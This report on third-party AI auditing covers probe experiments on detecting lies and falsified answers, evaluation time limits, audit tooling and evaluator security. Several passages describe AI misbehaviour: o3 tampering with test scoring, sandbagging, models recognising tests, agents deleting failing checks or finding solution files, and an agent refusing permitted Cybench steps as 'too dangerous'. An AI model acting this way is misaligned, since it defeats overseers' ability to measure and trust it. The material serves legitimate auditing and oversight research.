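Δ = | E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0] |

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for a person *x*, *A* marks the group, and E is an average. If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into two classes) on synthetic data, and rewarded or penalised unequal treatment to produce a wide range of gaps. The probe had to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries.

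More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs. Suppose a model approves about half of each group. If an auditor queries it about 50 people from each group, the difference in approval rates has a standard error of about 0.10, which is too large to detect most gaps. With 5,000 people from each group, the standard error falls to 0.01. The auditor could learn more from hidden layers about how the model treated the people in the sample, but little about anyone else.

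The benefit of more computing is probably due in part to the experiment's design. The probe's input grows with the number of queries, which left the smallest probes with only one or two neurons per layer. A real auditor could calculate the difference between two averages with almost no computing power. The result about data is more likely to apply outside the experiment.

### Why falsified answers escape a black-box audit

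In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's answer to a different one. For example, if the model rejects a loan applicant, the developer reports the model's "approve" for another applicant with a very similar file. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and falsified half of the answers this way. For each query, they picked the most similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

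They scored the probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple interpretation. Pick one falsified answer and one honest answer at random, and let the probe give each a suspicion score *s*. Then, leaving ties aside,

AUROC = P( *s*(falsified) > *s*(honest) )

A score of 1 means the probe always ranks the falsified answer as more suspicious, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

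The probe stayed at about 0.50 when it had only the model's yes-or-no answer, regardless of its number of queries and parameters. An answer of "approve" doesn't show which applicant it belongs to. To notice the swap, an auditor would already have to know the model's answer for this applicant, which is what it was asking the developer for.

A model's internals help because they retain some information about the input. On average, the score behind the answer added 0.08 to the AUROC and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, while the layer closest to the input added 0.05, presumably because it preserves details of the applicant that later layers discard. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little benefit, and a larger probe rarely helped.

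Access was therefore decisive, but it didn't make detection reliable. Those gains raise the average to only about 0.69, though this includes probes with very little data. A developer willing to falsify answers might also try to falsify activations. Goyal and colleagues argue that it is harder to fake many consistent layers than one output, but they didn't test this against a developer who tries to do so.

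A real black-box auditor, unlike the probe, can send the same query through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. Brundage and colleagues include a version of this check at their second level, where auditors develop statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public uses. The check works only for a model that is already on sale.

### Catching lies

The third task used four real language models with openly available weights, from Mistral, Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen), with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model, when instructed to deceive,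 gives a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

These are the average AUROC scores across the four models, for the largest probe:

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
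| The above and five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

An auditor with the text and word probabilities of 100 transcripts would score 0.73 at telling lies from honest replies. Having thirty times as many transcripts would raise the score to 0.90, while adding access to one hidden layer instead would raise it to 0.92. Given random pairs of a lie and an honest reply, the auditor would rank about 10 in 100 pairs the wrong way round with the extra transcripts, about 8 with the hidden layer, and about 2 with both. More data can therefore make up for most of the missing access, but having both is much better than having either alone.

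By the usual definition, the 0.90 isn't a black-box score, because it includes word probabilities. An auditor with nothing but the text reaches 0.86.

The trade-off between access and data also depends on the model. On Qwen, 100 transcripts with a hidden layer scored 0.98, far above the 0.88 for 3,000 transcripts without one. On Llama the difference was small, and on Gemma there was none. On Mistral, the larger set without a hidden layer scored higher, at 0.88 compared with 0.85. An access rule based on tests of one model could be badly wrong for another.

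Once the probe had one hidden layer, each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. The first result is useful in a negotiation, because one layer is a much smaller request than full white-box access.

Computing in this experiment means the size of the probe and excludes the computing needed to run the audited model, which was also small. Running about 21,000 transcripts through the four models to extract their activations took 2.4 hours of graphics processor time. These transcripts were single questions with short replies, so the figure can't be used to estimate the computing needed to test an agent that works on a software task for hours. For that kind of test, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have enough computing to run evaluations in parallel and repeat them.

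### Unfamiliar lies

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes, without further training, on three kinds of lie that were not in the probes' training data. In the first, a user announces a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In the second, the model chooses a different answer on a multiple-choice test than it normally does. In the third, it contradicts its usual description of its own character.

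With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. On Qwen, the score for denied knowledge was 0.87, but much of this came from telling denials apart from admissions. When the researchers kept only the replies in which the model denied knowing, the score was 0.62.

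The probes sometimes did worse with more access or more data. On the multiple-choice lies, the Llama and Mistral probes did better with text and word probabilities than with hidden layers. More transcripts also reduced the average score on unfamiliar lies for every probe that used hidden layers. At full access, the average fell from about 0.70 with 100 to 300 transcripts to 0.67 with 3,000. The results varied a good deal, though, and more data helped for some models and kinds of lie.

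The likely explanation is that the probes learned to recognise an instruction to deceive. The hidden instruction was part of the model's input, so it left traces in the activations even though the probe was never given its text. A probe that detects those traces will work well when the model was told to lie, but poorly when it lies for another reason. On Llama, performance dropped least for lies about the model's character, which can also follow a direct instruction to lie.

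This raises a concern about Apollo's proposal. An auditor worried about loss of control cares most about deception that nobody told the model to carry out, and has few confirmed examples of it for training a detector. Access to activations may still be worth having, since they improved the scores for most of the unfamiliar lies. But an auditor whose detector scores 0.99 on lies the auditor produced can't assume that it will catch other lies.

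### How far to trust these numbers

The experiment probably understates how well black-box auditors can detect lies. Its text-only probe received a compressed count of the words in each reply, without their order, and had no reference source to check the replies against. A person with an encyclopaedia could spot nearly all of the lies about cities and chemical elements from the text alone.

Fact-checking wouldn't expose the unfamiliar lies, but further questioning might. Liars' Bench tested each model's knowledge by asking it the same questions in neutral circumstances, and a black-box auditor can do the same. The probes couldn't, because they were run on fixed transcripts, which didn't allow follow-up questions. This method fails if a model tells the same lie every time or recognises the comparison as a test, and access to the model's internals would be most valuable in those cases.

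White-box auditors also had less access than they would have in reality. They could use probes to read activations, but they couldn't fine-tune the model, edit its reasoning or steer it. So the experiment doesn't test the methods that Casper and colleagues and Apollo mainly want access for, and its finding of diminishing returns applies only to reading more layers.

The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters each. The language models were real but well behind the frontier, and the researchers tested them for only one kind of fault. Goyal and colleagues accept that their curves may not hold for other audits and recommend that rules specify a combination of access, data and computing for each purpose.

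That recommendation is sound even if later work changes the exact numbers. An evaluator that wants to measure a fairness gap can give up access to the model's internals in exchange for enough queries, but one that suspects the developer of falsifying answers should not. Charnock and colleagues had warned that one aspect of access cannot substitute for another, and gave backdoors as an example of a fault that is very hard to find from outside. The experiment suggests that they were right about some audits but too pessimistic about others.

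### Time

Goyal and colleagues didn't vary the length of the audit, although they mention doing so as a possible extension. Time determines how much use evaluators can make of the access, documents and computing they are given. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests. They lack the time to design new ones, build software around the model to bring out its abilities, or repeat a failed run.

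The best-known complaint dates from April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models* quoted METR as saying that it did its evaluation in a relatively short time and with only simple agent software. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores. An updated version of the story, in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, clarified that METR had not meant to suggest it had less time than it had for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model.

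OpenAI reported that METR's work spanned 15 days and that METR saw some of the company's internal results. If those were calendar days, METR had about eleven working days, just over half the time the EU Code later called for. METR still found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts, and that in one task it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

More days of testing would have helped with the scores, but probably not with detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). METR noticed no sign of it in o3's outputs, but it would not necessarily show up there. Detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

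Later windows were often shorter. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. Few exact figures exist for 2026, partly because evaluators don't always publish them, but the testers' remarks to Axios also suggest shorter windows.

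The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was under similar pressure, though it had no launch date to meet. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance, and that they couldn't query the main model involved. Such an investigation can establish what happened on the points it covers, but it is unlikely to uncover other questions that should have been on the list.

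Longer tests tie up developers' staff and can delay a release, and the model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluator ends up testing a different model from the one released. Evaluators could reduce the delay by starting on earlier versions during training and keeping the last days for the final one, as METR and others did in part with o3. They would then need enough time at the end to check whether their earlier results still apply.

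## The tools auditors have and the tools they lack

An evaluator with three weeks to audit an unfamiliar model has little time to build tools, so the audit depends heavily on existing ones. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 tools and sorted them by stage of the audit. They counted anything that helps with an audit, including checklists and datasets. They also interviewed 35 people who audit AI or build audit tools, in 27 sessions, at 24 organisations ranging from large technology firms to newsrooms.

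| Stage | What the tools are for | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Stating the principles and criteria for the audit | 190 |
| Finding harms | Choosing which systems and which harms to investigate | 45 |
| Access infrastructure | Letting outsiders query a company's models or data under its control | 12 |
| Collecting data | Gathering evidence without going through those channels | 42 |
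| Analysing performance | Measuring and explaining what a system does | 120 |
| Communicating results | Presenting findings to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Getting somebody to act on the findings | 13 |

The numbers are approximate because the paper's text and table differ slightly. They add up to more than 390 because some tools serve several stages. Standards and performance analysis account for about three-quarters of the entries. The search ended in September 2023, before most of the software for testing AI agents existed, and covered mainly English-language tools from Western organisations. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a later workshop talk on the same research, puts the total above 400 and adds that evaluation tools often work in only one language.

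### Setting a standard

Auditors complained about standards even though the standards stage of an audit had more tools than any other. About 75 of these tools were statements of principle or similar documents, and only 8% of the tools for this stage came with code or data. Some interviewees found the tools too vague to work from, and one asked, "What are we auditing for?" *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), an earlier survey of 152 practitioners, found that only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

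AEF-1, STREAM and audit cards have since given auditors better standards to choose from, at least for frontier models. But an auditor can follow a standard and still do a poor audit. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) describes this problem in audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. It recommends that standards specify who is responsible for what, the minimum activities and the steps between them. It also warns against designing standards around auditors' existing habits, since the people who use a standard tend to want flexibility.

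Canada's industry department, by contrast, prefers flexible reporting templates. A standard can accommodate both positions. For example, it can require every auditor to check an automated grader against human judgement without prescribing the test questions.

Audits are still inconsistent despite the growing number of standards. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of how the parts of an AI system work together and found that their criteria varied significantly. More than two-thirds of the audits divided the evaluation among several parties. The review argues that this weakens an audit's legitimacy, which makes sense because nobody is clearly responsible for the conclusion.

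### Finding harms and collecting evidence

Auditors of a product already in use can start from reports of past failures, such as those in the AI Incident Database. Twitter once sought such reports through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, by letting outsiders look for bias in its image-cropping algorithm. Ojewale and colleagues point out that incident databases mostly record harms that have already happened, often rely on second-hand reports and may contain little about causes. The databases also can't show how common a failure is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. For a harm that nobody has yet suffered, such as a pathogen made with a model's help, auditors need experts who can describe how it might happen.

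Auditors can get evidence through a channel the company provides or collect it themselves. For-profit companies built 75% of the access infrastructure in the survey but only 19% of the tools for independent data collection. Several interviewees distrusted company channels because the company can close them, raise the price or leave out important details. Collecting data independently gives auditors more freedom but takes more work. One journalist described writing custom programs to gather data from websites and constantly having to repair the programs.

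The survey found no tools designed for organising and cleaning audit data, although a government auditor estimated that working out what the tables and columns meant was 90% of the job. This gap has narrowed for tests of language models, because the software that runs the tests now records results in a standard format. It probably remains wide for audits of hiring systems or welfare decisions, where each organisation keeps its records differently.

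### How a test runs in Inspect

A test framework is software that sends questions or tasks to a model, grades the results and keeps a record. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, developed with the software group Meridian Labs, is free and open-source. It comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations and can connect to over 20 model providers. In Inspect, an evaluation is called a task and has three parts:

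- The dataset contains the questions, each with a target, which is the right answer or guidance for grading.
- The solver produces the model's answer. It can send the question once, or it can run an agent that uses tools over many turns.
- The scorer compares the answer with the target, either by a fixed rule or by asking another model to judge.

Inspect saves every step in a log, so an auditor can later open a single question and see what the model wrote and why the scorer passed or failed it.

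One of Inspect's examples tests cybersecurity advice. It includes a question about how to store passwords securely, and the target answer includes strong hashing with salt, a standard way of scrambling passwords. A good answer can be worded in many ways, so the scorer uses a model to check whether the answer matches the target.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor runs 50 such questions and the scorer passes 35. The accuracy *p* is 0.70. The standard error for *n* questions is

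√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ) = √( 0.7 × 0.3 / 50 ) ≈ 0.065

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 13 percentage points, so the model's accuracy on questions of this kind is probably between 57% and 83%. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, halving it takes four times as many questions. A margin of 3 points would take about 900 questions.

Adding questions to a test doesn't correct for an inaccurate grader. If the grading model passes one in five incorrect answers and makes no other mistakes, a model with a true accuracy of 62.5% will score 70% on average. In Inspect's example, the model under test grades its own answers unless the auditor names another grader. This default is convenient for a quick trial but a poor choice for an audit, since models sometimes favour their own outputs.

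Test results also depend on the settings. In one of Inspect's hacking examples, the agent gets three attempts at each challenge. If it had a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt, it would succeed 78% of the time with three. Two auditors who ran the same test with different settings could both report accurately and still appear to contradict each other.

Singapore has a similar toolkit called Moonshot. It combines red-teaming with benchmarks, which its developer, the AI Verify Foundation, describes as "exam questions". Users can test commercial models with an access key, or write a short program called a connector to test a model on their own server. OECD's *Project Moonshot* lists developers, compliance teams and the owners of AI systems as the intended users. Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, is adding the tests from its Starter Kit for AI applications. An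 outside auditor can use all of this, but the company under audit can too, and it may have practised on the same questions.

### The July 2026 guidance

Ready-made tests take little effort to run, but they are easy to run badly. In July 2026, government institutes issued the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which is largely a guide to avoiding common mistakes with them.

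An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do will tune the instructions and settings until the score stops rising. If the final score comes from the same questions, it partly reflects how well the evaluator fitted the settings to those questions. The network therefore wants evaluators to split the data into three sets: two to five questions for exploring, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. Evaluators shouldn't look at the final set until they have finished tuning.

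This is sound, but it uses up many questions. A test with 200 questions leaves only 40 to 60 for the final result, and 50 questions gave a margin of 13 points in the example above. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and recognises that the absolute size of each set is what matters. Small evaluators may have to choose between tuning properly and measuring precisely, and the guidance leaves open which they should prioritise.

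Evaluators should also keep the full logs, including those of any model used as a grader, and record the exact version, provider and settings. The provider matters because some companies serve a compressed or badly configured copy of a model, which can perform worse than the original. The network suggests checking for this by comparing early results with published scores, such as the developer's own, and investigating large differences. That is a reasonable way to catch technical faults, but an auditor shouldn't keep adjusting the test until the results match the developer's.

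The network also warns that automation can draw evaluators towards questions that a machine can grade easily and away from the ability they care about. The tools in the 2023 survey show a similar imbalance, since only two were for qualitative analysis.

### Hidden test sets and canary strings

The most direct protection against leaked test questions is a hidden test set, or holdout, which the evaluator never publishes or shares.

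A holdout can also reveal whether the rest of the test has leaked. SecureBio regularly runs models on its holdout tasks and checks whether their scores differ from those on the other tasks. Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 shared questions right (80%) and 33 of 50 hidden ones (66%). The gap of 14 points could indicate a leak, but its margin of error is also about 14 points, so chance could just barely explain it. The hidden questions might also be harder. To rule this out, the evaluator should divide the questions between the two sets at random before releasing any.

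A canary string helps detect leaks of questions that the evaluator does share. It is a long random code that the evaluator puts in every file of the test and that should appear nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove the files that contain it. Auditors can give a model the first half of the code and see whether it produces the second half. If it does, the model was almost certainly trained on something that contained the code, and auditors should look more closely at its scores.

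A model that can't complete the canary string may still have been trained on the test questions. Somebody might have copied the questions without the string, or the model might have learned the answers without memorising the string. Canary strings also rely on developers to filter their data honestly. They are easy to add and worth including, but they mostly catch accidental contamination.

To test a model on a developer's servers, an evaluator has to send its hidden questions there, which reveals them to the developer. OpenAI reports that it has given outside assessors "zero-data retention where needed", meaning that it doesn't keep what they send. Without the secure computing tools that the next section covers, evaluators have to take a developer's word for this.

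### Reading long transcripts

An auditor can learn little from the final score of an agent that worked for days. The agent may have failed because a program it needed was missing, or succeeded because it came across the answer instead of working it out. The evidence is in the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, but transcripts have become too long to read.

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 that was given a research problem and had to produce a finished machine-learning paper. It used 79 sub-agents, whose work accounted for 89% of the nearly 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) generated in the run. As ordinary English prose, that would be roughly ten million words, which would take one person about four months to read full-time.

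Several tools help auditors examine transcripts. Docent lets an investigator ask a model questions about transcripts interactively. Inspect Scout runs scanners, which are automatic searches for a particular pattern. Transect builds on Scout and arranges a whole run along a timeline. Some of Transect's scanners extract recorded facts without AI, such as the number of tokens used at each step. Others use one or more models to label what the agent was doing. Each label links to the part of the transcript it describes, so a reviewer can check it.

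In the research example, Transect's timeline showed that the agent spent most of its effort on operational work and writing the manuscript, with little sign of sustained work on forming hypotheses. A reader of the finished paper could easily have missed this. But the example is a single run that the tool's developers chose as a demonstration, and they did not set out to measure how often the labels were right.

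The same researchers warn that such tools can make an evaluation harder to understand. The analyst chooses the judging model, the definitions and the unit of analysis, and different reasonable choices may produce different findings. The judging model also generates more text that someone has to check. Transect records these choices and shows how much repeated judgements or different models agree. But models can agree because they share the same misconception, so only a comparison with carefully checked human labels shows whether their judgements are correct.

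### How accurate are AI auditors?

AI already does part of the auditing. Inspect and Transect both come with instructions for coding agents, which can monitor tests, read logs and help write new scanners. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how accurately a model can do one of these jobs.

In their example, an AI agent did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges that it attempted ten times each. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the agent sometimes refused to take key steps, calling them "too dangerous". Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many of the refusals, because models phrase them in different ways. The researchers then wrote a scanner that used a model to sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to a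 persistent one.

They checked the scanner against 400 samples that a researcher had labelled. It chose the right category 99.0% of the time. On the simpler question of whether there was a refusal at all, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall *R*, the share of real cases that the scanner flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect scanner scores 1. With 400 samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 99.0% figure is about 97.5% to 99.6%, so chance alone can't explain the result.

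Refusals are easy to detect, though, because an agent that refuses usually says so. Dubois and colleagues report that model-based scanners look promising for explicit signs of cheating, but that their effectiveness varies and it's unclear how quickly they get worse as transcripts get longer. Scanners also sometimes start doing the task instead of grading it, or report content that isn't in the transcript. Requiring them to cite the relevant passage reduces these false reports. An auditor who switches to a new judging model has to repeat the validation, because different models interpret the same instructions differently.

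Accuracy on a balanced sample can also be misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain sabotage, and a scanner catches 99% of these but flags 1% of the innocent ones. It will flag 99 real cases and 999 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms will be correct. The scanner is still a great help, because people have to read about 1,100 transcripts instead of 100,000.

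Missed cases are harder to rule out. If a person reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts that the scanner did not flag and finds nothing, the share of missed cases could still be as high as 1%, or almost 1,000 transcripts. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is absent, which matters when even one instance would be catastrophic, unless the scanner has passed tests on planted examples.

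### Tools for looking inside a model

Older software for explaining a model's behaviour suits simple prediction systems. SHAP, the most popular performance tool in the survey on the code-sharing site GitHub, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, such as how far an applicant's income raised a credit score. Ojewale and colleagues cite research arguing that SHAP is easy to misuse, although official guidance often recommends it. More than 40% of the explainability tools in the survey were proprietary, which makes their methods harder for outsiders to check.

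Software for probing and steering language models is freely available for models with open weights, so the main obstacle to using it on closed models is lack of access. Auditors also need a collection of models with known faults to find weaknesses in their tools, such as probes' poor results on unfamiliar lies. Liars' Bench is a start, but a larger shared collection would help every evaluator.

### Models that recognise a test

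Evaluators can try to remove the clues that let a model recognise a test, but some are easy to miss. AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, produced error messages that included the name of the folder it ran in, which contained the word "benchmark". Researchers noticed only later that this revealed the test to the model.

An auditor can scan transcripts for places where the model mentions being tested. The network wants evaluators to report these mentions and discuss how they might affect the results, though a scan can't find awareness that the model never puts into words. The auditor also needs access to the chain of thought because, according to OpenAI, some sandbagging may be visible only there.

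Public tests may be the easiest for models to recognise as tests. Kili Technology, which sells data services for AI, reports figures from Meta's April 2026 safety report on the Muse Spark model. In 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, the model's output included a suspicion that it was being evaluated, compared with 2.0% on Meta's internal evaluations. The model may have seen the public benchmarks in training, or the internal evaluations may have contained different kinds of tasks. If the first explanation is right, hidden tests would be less familiar to models as well as harder to memorise.

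No current tool can certify that a model mistook a test for real use. Making tests more realistic and comparing them with ordinary use both help, but a test that is realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next.

### Models that cheat

A model can also get a high score without doing the task. The network's examples include searching for the answers online, switching off a check that fails, and finding a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators can cut off the internet and run the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed, but the incidents of summer 2026 showed that some sandboxes are not fully sealed.

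Dubois and colleagues recommend reading the transcripts of successful runs with suspiciously few steps, and of cases in which a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. They also recommend running several detection methods side by side and reading the cases where the methods give different results.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that even well-designed tests need log analysis, because agents solve complex tasks in ways that surprise their evaluators, so nobody can close every loophole in advance. This argument is persuasive, and it gets stronger as models improve, because a more capable agent will probably find more loopholes.

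A second objection is that "a win is a win", since a shortcut also takes skill. The paper answers that this confuses evaluation with deployment. An agent that deletes a failing check shows some ability, but not the ability to repair the program, which the test was meant to measure. The auditor should therefore report the score both with and without the cheating, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Reporting and following up

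Some of the remaining gaps are in software. Auditors would benefit from better tests in languages other than English, tools for cleaning data from deployed systems, and scanners that stay reliable on very long transcripts. A single capable team could build any of these and release it for free, as the UK institute did with Inspect.

Better software alone can't fill other gaps, because filling them requires many organisations to cooperate. The survey found only two tools for communicating results, both for visualising datasets, and no registry of audit reports. Audit cards and STREAM have since given evaluators better ways to write reports, but readers still need a place to find and compare them. The software for a registry would be trivial to write, but getting evaluators and developers to use it would be hard. Ideally, they would register each audit on the day it begins, so that the public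 can notice if a report never appears.

Incident databases also need first-hand accounts of failures, which are often in the records of the company responsible, and a better website won't provide them. Several of the people whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed wanted companies to be required to disclose their AI systems, including past audit results.

The most serious gap is in what happens after an audit is published. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, more than 65% of auditors named accountability, defined as a commitment by the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time, as an unmet need. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that audit reports make specific demands, such as a recall or a change to the product, because earlier research found that such demands strongly affect how companies respond. They are easy to add, and journalists can later check whether the company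 met them.

A developer can also agree to respond in writing. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst harm someone could do with the models after training them further. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat those experiments. OpenAI changed some of its methods in response, published which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it had rejected the others, so outsiders could judge its reasons. But OpenAI did this voluntarily, and a developer with worse results might not.

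Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, meaning that the auditor counts the refusal against the company. Auditors could do this without the developer's agreement. For example, an auditor who can't see a safety filter's records would report being unable to confirm that the filter works, rather than omit the subject. Financial auditors already have standards for qualifying their opinions in this way.

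Adverse inferences could be unfair when a developer has a good reason to withhold information but can't explain it publicly, so Brundage and colleagues also want a fair process for settling disputes. An adverse inference affects a developer only if somebody acts on the auditor's opinion, such as an insurer that raises its price or a customer that buys elsewhere.

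## How access can be given without leaking secrets

Counting a refusal of access against a developer is fair only if the developer had no good reason to refuse. Developers often cite security, and their argument has three steps:

1. Deep access exposes model weights, trade secrets and user data.
2. Evaluators are easier to break into than developers.
3. Developers should therefore keep evaluators' access narrow.

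In most audits, evaluators can study the secrets without taking them away, so for those audits the conclusion doesn't follow, even though both premises are partly true.

### What deep access exposes

Model weights are the most valuable secret, since anyone with a copy can run the model without its safeguards. The best case for caution is Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023, which Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recall in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. However, an evaluator can query, fine-tune and probe a model that stays on the developer's servers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, knew of no outside evaluator that had received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could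 keep its test questions private.

Trade secrets can leak in smaller pieces. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could work out a model's size from its output probabilities. This is possible because a language model calculates its scores for the next word from its last hidden layer:

*z* = *Wh*

Here *h* is a list of *d* numbers (the hidden layer), *z* is a much longer list with one score for every word the model knows, and *W* is a fixed table of weights. An evaluator can collect any number of score lists, but at most *d* of them can be independent, and the rest are combinations of those. The evaluator can learn *d*, the width of the layer, by finding this limit. Knowing the width might be mildly useful to a competitor, but it is far from having the model.

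Other leaks matter more. An evaluator with access to the safety filters may learn how to defeat them. One that works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

User data is the weakest reason to think that access must leak secrets, because many tests don't involve any. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the tests involved in the incidents ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data. An auditor would need user data only to study how people use a product or how the company handles real conversations.

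### The Access–Risk Matrix

The study by Hurel and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to map these risks. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published it in May 2026 with support from Google. It draws on three workshops and individual consultations with a total of 39 experts, including staff of developers and evaluators. It has seven categories of threat:

- model theft, by copying the weights or training an imitation on the model's answers;
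- capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model;
- model manipulation, such as planting a backdoor;
- jailbreaks and other ways past the safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- credential compromise, such as stolen passwords or access keys;
- access persistence, when an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends and somebody exploits it.

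The study adds weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome. The matrix rates eight kinds of access against all of these. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access.

| Kind of access | Threats with a high rating |
|---|---|
| Querying the model | Jailbreaks |
| Reading its internals | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing its internals | Manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, access persistence |
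| Configuration, such as system instructions | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connections around the model | Access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access. Much of this risk disappears if the evaluator works on a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes that copy afterwards, since no customer uses the altered model. The altered copy could still help someone do harm while it exists, so the developer has to control who can query it.

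The row on reading internals combines activations with weights, which makes it too broad to settle a negotiation over access. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, access to a single hidden layer provided most of the benefit for detecting lies. Yet a request for that layer alone gets the same high rating for model theft as a request to download the whole model.

Hurel and colleagues call their risk ratings indicative, and many of their examples come from outside third-party evaluation. The ratings also include risk that exists without the evaluator's access. Any customer can try to jailbreak a released model, for example, so a developer should count only the risk that the evaluator's access adds. Google has an obvious interest in how people think about these risks, but the study rejects blanket restrictions and recommends matching the protections to each evaluation.

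### Are evaluators easier to break into?

METR has published more than most evaluators about how it protects secrets. As of February 2026, METR sorted information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and put the level in the names of documents and chat channels. At the strictest level, only the researchers on an evaluation knew which unreleased model they were testing, and they referred to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". Nobody else at METR could generate or read its outputs.

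New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. The policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry that shows up on a meeting-room display. Even saying that METR does *not* have access to a model can leak information, because it narrows down which models METR might have access to.

These measures didn't prevent two security incidents, which METR (2026) disclosed that August. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server when a flaw in the researcher's app silently switched off the login check. An attacker obtained a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice partly because evaluators routinely use models heavily. The developer had also provided the credits for free, so there was no natural limit on spending.

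In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for querying one of its databases. A bug in the tool could have let someone read unpublished evaluation data, including some outputs from sensitive models that METR had put in the database by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes the attackers never discovered it and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added spending alerts where possible.

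The incidents lend some support to the second premise, since one personal server still exposed an evaluator that had careful written rules. But the silos worked in March, when the thief got a key only to models that anyone can pay to use. METR says the sensitive data it handles includes transcripts, access keys and information about how companies train their models, but doesn't mention weights. Developers also face theft. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres. This evidence doesn't show whether evaluators or developers are breached more often.

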